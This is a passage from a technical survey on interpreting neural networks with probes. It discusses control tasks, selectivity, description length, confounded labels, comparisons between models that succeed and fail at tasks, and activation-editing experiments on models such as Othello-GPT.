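A researcher could also train a twin for the adder, using lines where the answer is the sum of the first and third numbers, so that 24, 37 and 15 give 39. The twin does not need 24 + 37 to produce its answer. If a probe finds 61 at the token 37 equally well in both models, its score on the original adder is not evidence of a step in the addition. If the probe finds 61 only in the original adder, training on the full sum must have put it there. Even then, the adder might not use the number, which only an intervention can test.

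### Control tasks and selectivity

Another approach is to give the probe something to learn that the model can't have learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) does this for part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, to each word of a text. Its control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

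They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. The table gives accuracies in percent. The accuracies on random tags for the untrained network and layer 2 are calculated from the published selectivities.

| Network and probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
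| ELMo layer 1, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2, linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained, nonlinear | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1, nonlinear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2, nonlinear | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On layer 1, the nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real tags but 21.6 points better on the random ones. Its hidden layer of 1,000 units mainly gives it more capacity to memorise. With 10 hidden units, it still got 97.2% of the real tags right, while its accuracy on the random tags fell to 80.6%. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and hidden units during training, is a common way to limit probes, but it hardly changed the selectivity.

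Selectivity can also be evidence that a layer has learned something about parts of speech when its probe barely beats the random-weights baseline. A linear probe on ELMo's layer 2 scores only 0.3 points higher on the real tags than one on the untrained network, but it scores lower on the random tags, which shows that word identities are harder to read from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang infer that, to predict the real tags, the probe must be relying on something ELMo learned.

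A less selective probe is sometimes the better choice. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. On layer 1, a nonlinear probe got 92.3% right and a simpler one got 89.0%. The nonlinear probe did even better on the control task, at 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative. The researchers still think some of the syntactic information may be present only in nonlinear form, and they would accept a nonlinear probe here if its settings were chosen with selectivity in mind.

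Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, although remembering words is part of knowing a language. They also note that a lookup table solves the control task as well as anything can. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads properties out by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. It reports that this method reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. Random tags depend on word identity, which a representation may make easy or hard to read, so the control score doesn't measure the probe alone.

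*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent for choosing among probes. The two controls can still give different results for a particular layer, as they did for ELMo's second.

Random labels are less useful for most synthetic tasks. A control task for the adder would give each pair of addends a random number in place of its sum. If the test contained only new pairs, no probe could beat chance, and the selectivity would be almost the same as the ordinary accuracy. Random labels therefore can't detect whether the probe is doing the addition itself, which is the concern with the adder.

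A better control for this is another quantity that is just as hard to compute, such as the difference 24 − 37 = −13. The sum and the difference each have 199 possible values, with the same pattern of frequencies, and a linear probe can compute either from copied addends. If the probe finds the sum 97% of the time and the difference 30% of the time, the model must have made the sum easier to decode. If both scores are 97%, the result is inconclusive, because the model may hold only the addends or the sum as well. Studies of models trained on programs have used a related control that changes the meaning of the program's commands.

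### Testing on new combinations

Holding out combinations of values prevents a probe from succeeding by lookup. In the modulo 23 example, the researcher could fit the probe to 429 of the 529 pairs, chosen so that each number appears among them, and test it on the other 100. A probe that had used random features to memorise the 429 answers would probably do much worse on the rest. This control is useless for exclusive-or, because any three of the four cases are compatible with either answer for the fourth.

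Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, measured how much such repetition matters in 17 datasets that researchers use to probe pretrained models for grammar and meaning. In one part-of-speech dataset, a lookup table made from the probe's training data solved 90% of the test items. Once they removed those items, a linear probe scored 79.7% on BERT and 25.9% on a BERT with random weights. The drops they report imply that the scores on the full test set were about 94% and 63%. So the untrained network's score on the full set came largely from words that the probe had memorised.

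Even after the repeated items were removed, probes sometimes scored nearly as well on the untrained network as on BERT. In one dataset, a probe that classified whether two words were grammatically linked scored 64.5% on BERT and 63.1% on the untrained network. A nonlinear probe scored 86.7% and 80.1%, respectively. In the adder, a linear probe that adds two copied numbers would easily pass a test on new pairs, because the rule it learned works for every pair.

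### Counting the cost of the probe

Description-length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020, charges for the effort of extracting a label as well as for errors. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a probe and then whatever corrections the receiver needs to recover every label. The total cost in bits is

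−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + K,

where the sum measures how badly the probe predicts the labels and K is the cost of describing the probe. For simple probes with p parameters and n examples, K is roughly (p/2) log₂ n.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Sending them without a probe takes 1,000 bits. With a 200-parameter probe that predicts every label correctly, it takes about 997 bits, and with an equally accurate 20-parameter probe, about 100. Both probes have 100% accuracy, but the second uses a much simpler relation between the activations and the labels.

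We can also measure the description length without counting parameters. The sender transmits the labels in batches, and after each batch the receiver refits the probe to all the labels received so far and uses it to decode the next batch. Each label takes more bits while the probe is still guessing and fewer once it has learned the relation, so the total is low if the probe needs few examples. A linear probe would need fewer examples to learn the exclusive-or of two bits if a trained network represented it as one large, clear direction than if the probe had to assemble it from small random features.

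Voita and Titov found much shorter descriptions for trained ELMo than for a random network, even on tasks where the accuracies were very similar. Ray Choudhury and Kalra, who report this result, doubt that description length is the better measure when there is plenty of data. For the same kind of probe and the same number of examples, the approximation for K is the same for both networks, so any difference must come from the quality of the predictions, which an ordinary probe also measures.

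Their argument uses an approximation for large datasets, so they limit their criticism to that case. With little data, how fast the probe learns can be informative. Hewitt and Liang cite an earlier study by Zhang and Bowman in which probes did almost equally well on trained and untrained networks until the researchers reduced the number of training examples, after which probes did clearly better on the trained networks. A short description still doesn't show that the model computed the label, because some labels, such as whether an Othello square is occupied, are easy to read from the raw input. Researchers therefore need to measure the description length for the raw input and the untrained network too.

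### Labels that coincide with something else

All these controls can miss a probe that predicts the right labels by detecting something else that always occurs with them. Three 2026 studies of pretrained language models show how this can happen and how to test for it. Those models learned from large amounts of ordinary text, so nobody knows what their training data contained, but the same problem can arise with synthetic data.

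Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, asked whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently. They used 250 problems each from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation of some observations). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from a single benchmark with its own style, so the probe may only have detected the benchmark.

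The researchers used regression to remove from the activations everything that could be predicted linearly from the benchmark, the number of answer options and response length. The probe's accuracy then fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the separation is entirely due to format.

This conclusion is too strong. The benchmark and the label carry the same information, so the regression removes the average difference between the three kinds of problem, whatever caused it. Accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model used three separate methods. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version that removes only the number of options and the response length to future work. They also report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that sees only the number of options. This is puzzling, because only the abduction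 problems have two options, so a simple rule should get 67%.

They also pushed the model's activations from one kind of reasoning towards another. This rescued 40.0% of problems that the model had got wrong, compared with 31.7% for pushes in random directions, but the test included at most 15 problems, so the difference is weak evidence either way. The study does show that the original score of 100% can't establish whether the probe detected a kind of reasoning or a kind of exam paper. Telling the two apart requires problems that share a format but differ in the reasoning they need, so the uniform sentences that Davis disliked in iGSM are an advantage here.

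If a clue can't be removed from the data, the control can include it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which also studies pretrained models, probes the hidden states along a written chain of reasoning to predict which of them succeed when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but breaks any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The same design would also suit iGSM, with the "necessary" labels shuffled among quantities that the text mentions equally often.

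*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) addressed how answer correctness can confound any claim about how a model solves a task. They had three pretrained models multiply two-digit numbers by writing out two partial products and then adding them. For 62 × 79, the partial products are 558 and 4,340, and the sum is 4,898. To test whether a model was adding the numbers it had written, they changed one partial product by up to 9 and let the model continue. If 558 becomes 563 and the model writes 4,903, it is following the written steps. They counted a problem as "tracked" if the model did this for either partial product, and as "recalled" otherwise.

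They then trained linear probes to predict this label from the activation just before the sum, with the partial products left unchanged. The label describes what the model does, so a probe can't get it by doing the multiplication. But if correct answers and tracked steps tend to occur together, the probe could instead be detecting whether the model is likely to be right.

To test whether the probes were only detecting correct answers, Hong and colleagues compared cases where the model followed its written steps but got the wrong answer with cases where it got the right answer without following them. A probe for correctness would give the second group higher scores, but the probes scored the first group higher. For Gemma 2 9B, the average score for "tracked" was 0.595 in the first group and 0.496 in the second. For Qwen3 8B, the averages were 0.585 and 0.340.

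So the probes don't detect only correctness, though the result for Gemma is less convincing because its two averages are close. Correctness may still affect the scores, and measuring how much would require comparing right and wrong answers among problems where the model followed its steps. The "recalled" group is also mixed, since it includes cases where the model responded to the changed number but added incorrectly. Some pairs of numbers may be easier to recall than others, so a probe given only the two numbers would be a useful baseline here too.

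## Comparisons between models that solve the task and models that fail

The controls described so far don't test whether the model answers correctly. A probe for the partial sum could score higher on an adder than on the raw input, an untrained network and a twin model, even if the adder gets most of its sums wrong. Such an adder has no working method for the probe to reveal, so the high score must have another explanation.

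### Four combinations of model and probe

A model can solve its task or fail, and a probe can find its target variable or miss it. Both are matters of degree, but the clear-cut cases show what can be inferred. The table gives these cases for the adder and its partial sum.

| | The probe finds the partial sum | The probe misses the partial sum |
|---|---|---|
| The model adds correctly | The sum may be a step in the model's method | The model probably uses another method, or holds the sum where the probe can't read it |
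| The model fails | The sum may be left over from the input, or the model may compute it and go wrong later | Training may simply have failed |

If a probe can decode a partial sum from a model that adds correctly, that sum may be a step in the model's calculation. Researchers can test this using baselines and interventions.

If the probe doesn't find the sum in a working adder, that is evidence that the adder uses some method other than adding from left to right, which would produce 61 as a partial sum. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the probe would have found the sum if it had been there. A researcher can check by training another adder with an extra loss term that forces the partial sum into the activation at the token 37, and then fitting the same kind of probe to that adder.

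A good probe score on a model that fails at addition doesn't show whether the model computed 61 and then made an error or only copied the addends. The unsound chess model trained together with its probe is a similar case.

The least informative combination is a model that fails to add and a probe that finds no partial sum. If training stopped too early or got stuck, the partial sum would be missing whether successful adders of this design work from left to right, by columns or in some other way. The null result is about equally likely in each case, so it doesn't help decide between them.

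### An invented comparison of two designs

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two network designs, A or B, represents partial sums better. She trains a model of each design to add numbers, fits a probe to each, and tests both on the same 1,000 problems.

| | Adder A | Adder B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems answered correctly | 900 | 400 |
| Probe right, where the answer is right | 882 of 900 (98%) | 392 of 400 (98%) |
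| Probe right, where the answer is wrong | 50 of 100 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Probe right overall | 93.2% | 69.2% |

The probe does well when the answer is right and badly when it is wrong, to the same degree for both adders. The 24-point gap in overall scores comes entirely from B's larger number of wrong answers, so it doesn't show that design A is better at representing partial sums. B may only have needed longer training or a different learning rate.

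Splitting the scores only partly helps, because the 400 problems B solves may be easier than the 900 A solves. It would be fairer to compare the models only on problems that both solve. Better still, she could train both designs until they reach the same accuracy.

On 50 of A's 100 wrong answers, the probe's reading of the partial sum was also wrong. Suppose that in 40 of those 50 cases the answer equals the probe's reading plus the third number, as when the probe reads 71 for 24 + 37 + 15 and the adder answers 86. The natural explanation is that the adder got the partial sum wrong and then added the third number correctly. Difficult problems could cause both mistakes independently, but difficulty alone wouldn't make them match in this way. For this test, the probe should be fitted only to problems that the adder answers correctly, because on the others the true partial sum may be the wrong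 label for what the activation holds.

Failed runs can distort a comparison between tasks in the same way. A forum post, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, compares networks trained on two groups with identical character tables, a standard summary of a group's structure. Networks learned to generalise in 129 of 138 runs for one group and in 112 for the other. The author also tested whether cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group, were easier to decode for one group than for the other, and found no difference.

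Averaging over all runs could have produced a difference between the groups even if the successful networks were alike. Suppose a probe could identify cosets with 90% accuracy in every network that generalised and 50% in every network that didn't. With 138 runs for each group, the averages would be 87% and 82% only because more runs failed in one group than in the other.

### One model before and after it learns

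Following a single model through training lets researchers compare failure with success without changing the design or the data. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, did this with Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Their version has five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training examples contains five pairs of grids, followed by a random program of six to ten commands that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The states in between never appear in the text. In the test, the model sees five new pairs and has to write a program that works for all of them.

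The model, a 350-million-parameter transformer, wrote a correct program in 92.4% of cases by the end of training. This figure stayed at around 10% for the first half of training, then reached 25% over the next quarter as the programs became much more varied. Most of the improvement came in the last quarter.

At regular intervals during training, Jin and Rinard recorded the activations while the model wrote its programs and averaged them over the layers. They then fitted one linear and two nonlinear probes to predict three facts about the robot after each command: its direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The labels came from running the program the model wrote, whether or not it was correct.

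In the first half of training, the probes' scores were erratic and sometimes high. At one point, the model answered every problem with nine commands to pick up a marker. A robot following this program never moves or turns, so its position relative to the start is always the same and it keeps facing the direction given in the input. This made the labels easy to predict, so the probe scored well even though the model was failing the task.

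The probe scores fell to a minimum as the programs became more varied, then rose with the model's accuracy. Over the second half of training, a linear fit between score and accuracy explains 90% of the variance for the linear probe and 82% for the nonlinear probe with two hidden layers. These fits are weaker evidence than they seem, because the published p-values imply only nine snapshots, all from one training run, and two quantities that both rise over time will usually be correlated.

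Jin and Rinard also tested more directly whether the probes themselves were interpreting the programs. If the activations held only the input grids and the commands written so far, a probe could learn to run the program itself, and it should learn just as easily when the commands have different meanings. They therefore kept the programs and activations unchanged but gave the commands new meanings, worked out where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes to predict those positions.

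The "flip" language swaps left and right turns. The "adversarial" language changes all five commands: picking up a marker becomes a right turn, putting one down becomes a left turn, the old right turn becomes a move, the old left turn becomes a right turn, and the old move becomes a left turn. The table gives the scores at the end of training. Each score is the geometric mean, in percent, of the accuracies for the three facts.

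| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, so Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the activations hold only a list of commands.

The adversarial language isn't an entirely fair control. Four of its five commands turn the robot, compared with two of five in the original, so a probe working from a list of commands would have more turns to track, which may explain some of the drop. The flip language avoids this problem because its paths are mirror images of the original ones, apart from the effect of obstacles. But that also makes the new labels easy to derive from a representation of the original states, so the flip control probably understates what the model has learned. The gap is 5.9 points for the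 linear probe and only 1.7 for the probe with two hidden layers, which suggests that the more powerful probe did much of the computation itself in either language.

The flip control is most convincing when it is applied throughout training. In the first half of training, the original and flipped scores were nearly equal, even when both were high. The gap then grew as the programs became more accurate. The early high scores therefore came from computation by the probe itself, which could not be determined from the raw scores alone.

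### Equal training or equal accuracy

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training the same 12-layer transformer. The models learned facts about 1,000 invented entities and practised questions that combine those facts, such as which of three people is tallest. One version gave only the answer, while the other wrote out the relevant facts first. The test questions were about entities that had appeared in training only in single facts, never in combined questions.

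After training, the answer-only model was right on 91% of comparisons between three entities and the model that wrote out its steps on 96%, so both had largely solved the task. In the answer-only model, linear probes could not decode the final answer from the early layers but could from the middle ones, and most clearly near the output. In the model that wrote out its steps, they could decode it from every layer. Pengmei and colleagues attribute this to the written steps, which are part of the model's input by the time it answers and leave it little to work out. Its early layers may therefore be doing no more than those of the answer-only model.

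Comparisons between models would be harder to interpret halfway through training, because models learn at different speeds. Pengmei and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to accuracy over training. On the curves for one version of their sorting task, accuracy after 100,000 steps is about 52% for lists of three and under 4% for lists of five, though the second curve eventually levels off at 74%. Anyone who probed both models at that step might attribute a difference in the results to the length of the list, when one model had half learned the task and the other had barely started. It would be better to compare the models when their accuracies are equal.

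A model that solves the task may not use the method the researcher has in mind. Partway through training, the models that wrote out their steps often gave the right answer after wrong or missing steps, and the answers and steps agreed only later. At this stage, a probe might find the intermediate facts even though the model was getting its answers by a shortcut.

### Right answers from different methods

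Two fully trained models can also reach the same accuracy in different ways. In an informal forum report from 2026, a researcher trained two eight-layer transformers to combine six elements of D3, the group of rearrangements of three objects. The first model trained with a loss only on the final answer, and later with a loss on every token, while the second had the usual loss on every token throughout. Both reached nearly 100% accuracy.

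The researcher used the logit lens to look for the running result after each element. In the first model, most of these results were visible, and those further along the list tended to appear at later layers, as a step-by-step calculation requires. In the second model, none could be read with better than chance accuracy (17%) before the final position, where the answer began to emerge at layer 3. A step-by-step calculation could not have finished by layer 3, because it needs a new layer for each combination.

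The researcher then set the activations at the intermediate positions to zero. Doing this at the layer where the next step should read the running result destroyed the first model's accuracy but not the second's. Doing it after that layer harmed neither model. Even the first model seemed to depart from the step-by-step method at the fifth step.

The report describes the second model as having memorised the answer to every list, but the model could instead have combined neighbouring elements in parallel. The logit lens could miss the intermediate results, because it detects a value only if the model stores it in the form it uses for its output. The evidence does rule out the step-by-step method fairly well.

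This is one author's account of two models, and the author stresses that the results depended on the random seed and that training was "flaky". But even two models are enough to show that success at a task doesn't show which algorithm a model uses. Someone who had studied only the first model could easily have concluded that transformers combine rearrangements from left to right.

Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, noticed a similar divide between training runs with identical settings. They trained small networks to combine two elements of a group. One group was S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Half of these rearrangements are "even", meaning they take an even number of swaps. The researchers used linear probes to predict whether both elements in a pair were even, and control probes to predict whether both belonged to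 a random set of 60 elements.

The probes could detect the even rearrangements in transformers that took more than 100 passes through the training data to learn S5, but not in those that took 20 to 50. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the later solutions are cleaner because they tend to arise through grokking, a delayed switch from memorising to generalising that researchers have studied closely in modular addition. Probing may fail on one accurate model and succeed on another trained in the same way.

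### When a probe finds nothing

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, report null results for both successful and failed models. They studied small transformers that produce six vectors, called latent thoughts, in place of written steps. The task starts with a number s₁ = x₁ and repeatedly computes

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (modulo 50).

On chains of two or three steps, probes and the logit lens found the intermediate results in the latent thoughts. On chains of four or more, only the last one or two intermediate results were reliably decodable. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate result could no longer be decoded.

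Their explanation is that arithmetic modulo 50 often makes earlier results irrelevant. If the next step multiplies by 10 and adds 1, previous results of 2, 7 and 12 give 21, 71 and 121, which all leave a remainder of 21 after division by 50. The model therefore needs only the previous result's remainder after division by 5. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose information like this. With a prime modulus, no nonzero multiplier loses information, so every earlier input continues to matter.

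The probes did not find the early results modulo 50 in these models, although Liang and Pan describe the models as succeeding on the task. Because of how the arithmetic works, a model could often succeed without keeping a full record of the early steps. The missing results are therefore evidence against a complete step-by-step calculation, at least in a form that the probes could read.

The null result for prime moduli can't show how models solve the task because, as the researchers report, the models largely fail to learn it. The result fits their theory that these chains are too hard to compress into six vectors, but a model that had failed to learn for any other reason would probably have given the same result.

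Even when a model solves the task, a null result can be hard to interpret. Kvinge and colleagues also looked for signs that their networks treated the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged as 0 does in addition, as special. Accuracy on problems with the identity rose in step with accuracy on all problems, so there was no sign that a network learned the rule at a particular moment. When the researchers left some elements out of training, no network could reliably combine them with the identity. They say it is unclear whether the networks never learned the concept or the tests were too crude to detect it.

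The networks were accurate, so failed training can't explain this result, but there are good reasons to doubt the tests. Only 239 of the 14,400 problems in S5 involve the identity, so a special rule for it would help little, and a network that had one might show no visible jump in accuracy. The test with unseen elements is even harder to interpret. Training never adjusts the input weights for an element left out of the training inputs, so the network has no way to connect that element as an input with the same element as an answer. It could have learned to copy whatever element is paired with the identity and still fail the test. Kvinge and colleagues could not think of a way to look for the identity in the activations, so they had no probe result that might settle the question.

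### What failed models can reveal

There is also a good case for studying failed models. Researchers often want to know why a model fails, and a missing intermediate value may explain the failure.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared two transformers of the same size, each with two layers, at multiplying four-digit numbers. They trained one on questions and answers only, and it got less than 1% of products right. They trained the other on written steps as well, gradually removing the steps until it had to give the answer directly, and it got every product right. Increasing the first kind of model to 12 layers didn't help.

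Bai and colleagues used linear probes to predict a running value for each digit of the answer, which is the sum of the digit products for that position plus the carry from the previous one. For 12 × 34, the running value is 2 × 4 = 8 at the units and 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 at the tens. The tens digit is therefore 0, and the 1 carries to the hundreds, where the running value is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. The answer is 408. At the middle and late digits they tested, the probes recovered the running values much more accurately from the successful model than from the failed one.

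The difference in the probes' errors could be a by-product of failure rather than its cause. Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the failed training with an extra loss term that rewarded a linear probe's accurate prediction of the running value. The model then learned to multiply perfectly without seeing written steps. This is much better evidence for their diagnosis than the probe scores alone, because it shows that supplying the missing value is enough to make training succeed. Other kinds of help may also work, as gradually removing the written steps did.

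A model that fails the task can also hold correct intermediate values. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes small models that scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication. When one of them multiplied 983 by 43, it wrote all six partial products correctly (36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9) but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The model had learned the multiplications but not how to add six numbers in one step.

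Pengmei and colleagues found the same pattern in a task where the model had to name the only entity that met several conditions. With two conditions, the written intermediate steps were correct 93% of the time on unfamiliar entities, but the final answer was correct only 1% of the time. With three conditions, the figures were 84% and 7%. The models could often list the entities that met each condition but rarely found the one that was on every list.

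In both cases, the correct values were in the written steps, so nobody needed a probe to find them. If a model doesn't write out its intermediate steps, a probe could locate the fault in the same way, provided the probe isn't computing the values itself. Ye and colleagues tried this with their iGSM model's mistakes, with mixed results.

However, correct fragments in a failed model may not be parts of the right method. *Faith and Fate* (2023) attributes many partly correct answers to simple patterns that link a few input features to part of the output. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without being partway to learning long multiplication. The model that failed at multiplication in the comparison by Bai and colleagues fits this account fairly well. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one early,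 then the third-lowest, and never learned the four in between.

### The claim that survives

These cases narrow the claim that a probe can show how a model solves a task only if the model solves it. The claim should apply to each stage of a calculation, because a model can fail at multiplication while reliably computing partial products. More exactly, a probe can show how a model carries out a stage only on problems where the model gets that stage right to a stated standard.

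Under this version, a probe could help explain how the failed multiplier gets its last digit or how the tiny transformers multiply single digits, but not how either does long multiplication. Where a stage fails, a probe can still show which values the model holds and where they stop being correct, provided controls rule out that the probe is computing them from the input. If the probe doesn't find a value at that point, this supports a diagnosis only with further evidence, such as a successful model of the same design in which the same kind of probe finds the value, or a repair like the one Bai and colleagues made.

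The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Both D3 models met it, and only one of them was calculating mostly step by step.

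## Intervention experiments on what the probe finds

A probe can pass every control on a model that solves its task, even if the model doesn't use the value the probe finds. To test whether the model uses the value, a researcher changes it in the activations during a run, keeps the input the same, and checks whether the output becomes correct for the new value. She has to state the expected output beforehand, because almost any large change to the activations will alter the output. In the adder, changing the partial sum from 61 to 70 should give 85. An answer of 12 would only show that the edit had damaged something.

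### One flipped disc

Othello suits such experiments because its rules determine the legal moves on any board, including boards that no game can reach. A game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, where the letter gives the row and the number the column. Suppose black opens at C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White now has one disc, on E4, and three legal moves: C4 traps D4, C6 traps D5, and E6 traps E5.

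The researcher runs Othello-GPT on this one-move game and edits its activations until a probe classifies D5 as white. On the edited board, C4 and E6 are still legal, but C6 is not, because it no longer traps a black disc. B5, D3 and F5 become legal, since each traps a black disc against the white one on D5. A model that uses the board should now give the highest probabilities to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. It can't have memorised these moves for this board, because the board has three black discs and two white ones, and black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white one.

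Li and colleagues scored such edits by taking as many of the model's top moves as there are legal moves on the edited board, here five. They counted the illegal moves among these and the legal moves left out. If the edit did nothing and C4, C6 and E6 stayed at the top, the model would make between two and six errors, depending on the other two moves.

### Editing by gradient and by addition

To make the edit, Li and colleagues used their nonlinear probe for colours. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation x until the probe reported the edited board B′, by repeating the step

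x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p is the probe, L its loss and α the step size. They edited only the position of the latest move, starting at one layer and repeating the edit after every later layer. A single edit is unlikely to be enough, because the model can still draw on earlier activations that contain the old board. In one example, the probe showed the disc back in its original colour one layer after the first edit, but the new colour held after further edits.

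The experiment covered 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. When the edit started at the best layer, the model made an average of 0.12 errors on the first set and 0.06 on the second, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without an edit. Each wrong move on the model's list displaces a right one and so counts as two errors, which means that an average of 0.12 leaves at most 6% of the edited cases with any error. This is strong evidence that the model uses the board state that the probe finds, because the edit was computed only from the probe's loss, without using the list of legal moves.

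Li and colleagues also flipped each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the model's top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For C6 in the example, these would be D5 and E4. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a model that predicts strategic moves.

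Nanda and colleagues used the "mine" and "yours" labels to make a much simpler edit. They added a multiple of the linear probe's direction for the new label to the residual stream at every layer, without repeated gradient steps. They also tried erasing a disc, which no Othello move can do. The table gives the average number of errors over 1,000 cases.

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Added direction |
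|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

In a separate test on 1,000 late positions, where the legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the board, the average was still only 0.112.

The direction for discs that had just been flipped had a weaker effect. Subtracting it for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486. This suggests that the model uses information about flips. But a disc that the opponent has just flipped always belongs to the opponent, so the direction may overlap with the one for "yours", and part of the effect could come from directly editing the model's representation of the board.

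### Removing a variable

Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed a different kind of edit in 2021, called amnesic probing. It removes the information that a probe uses to predict a variable and measures how the model's behaviour changes. If a linear probe reads the variable along a direction u of length one, the edited activation is

h′ = h − (h · u)u,

which gives the same reading along u for every input. A variable with many values, such as the partial sum, may require removing several directions.

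Removal doesn't predict a specific new output, so a drop in accuracy is harder to interpret than a successful flip. Suppose an adder stores its two addends along separate directions of equal strength and adds them by columns in later layers. A linear probe can read the sum from the two directions combined. Removing this combined direction leaves only the difference between the addends, so the model can't distinguish 24 and 37 from 34 and 47. It can no longer add, even though it never stored the sum as an intermediate step. Removing random directions would control for general damage, but it wouldn't reveal this problem. If accuracy stays the same, the variable may have survived in a nonlinear form.

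Changing the value can mislead in a similar way. In an adder that stores only the addends, the smallest edit that moves the probe's reading from 61 to 70 raises each addend by 4.5. If later layers add up whatever they receive, the answer also rises by 9, to 85, as predicted, even though the model hadn't yet computed the partial sum. The edit shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model has already done the addition. This is less of a concern for the Othello board, because no weighted sum of the moves can express who owns a square.

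### Boards that edits hardly affect

An accurate probe doesn't guarantee a successful edit, even in Othello. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained models with one to eight layers. Even the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, chose a legal move 94.9% of the time. In the eight-layer model, a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right on 90.8% of squares after the first layer, and probes on the first layers of the smaller models were similarly accurate.

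They then took positions with two possible next moves, ran the model on the game with one move, and edited a single layer so that the probe decoded the board after the other move. If the model used the board at that layer, its output should resemble its normal output after the other move. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no apparent effect in the eight-layer model's last two layers, although the probe was 99.5% accurate there. They also had little effect in one-layer models, while a model with four layers and one head responded much like the eight-layer one.

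Hazineh and colleagues conclude that deep models use the board and shallow ones do not. But in a one-layer model, the probe reads the board after the only layer. Just the output step remains, so no later layer can work out legal moves from the board. The last layers of the deep model have nearly the same limitation. Much of the 91% accuracy may also come from the probe itself, which can assign each square to whoever played there.

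### One board under two sets of rules

A successful edit shows that a model uses the board, but not which rules the model applies to it. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on mixtures of two games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear and a player may move next to any of their own discs. The researchers fitted separate linear probes for each game, then used the probe from one game to edit the board in the other.

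These borrowed probes worked nearly as well as the matching ones, even for standard Othello and the variant that removes discs, where the two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67 (1 means identical). The mixed models seem to use one representation of the board across the games.

Chawla and colleagues changed the model's choice of rules separately from its representation of the board. They used openings that were legal in both standard Othello and the outermost-flip variant, and measured the probability the model gave to moves that were legal in only one of the games. Before the edit, 48% of this probability went to standard moves. Editing a small group of components in layers 4 and 5 raised the share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction of the edit. A similar edit to another attention head in layer 5 did not change it. Editing only the board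 would have revealed a working representation in both games, but not how the model determines which moves are legal.

### Four rule sets and a world of moving discs

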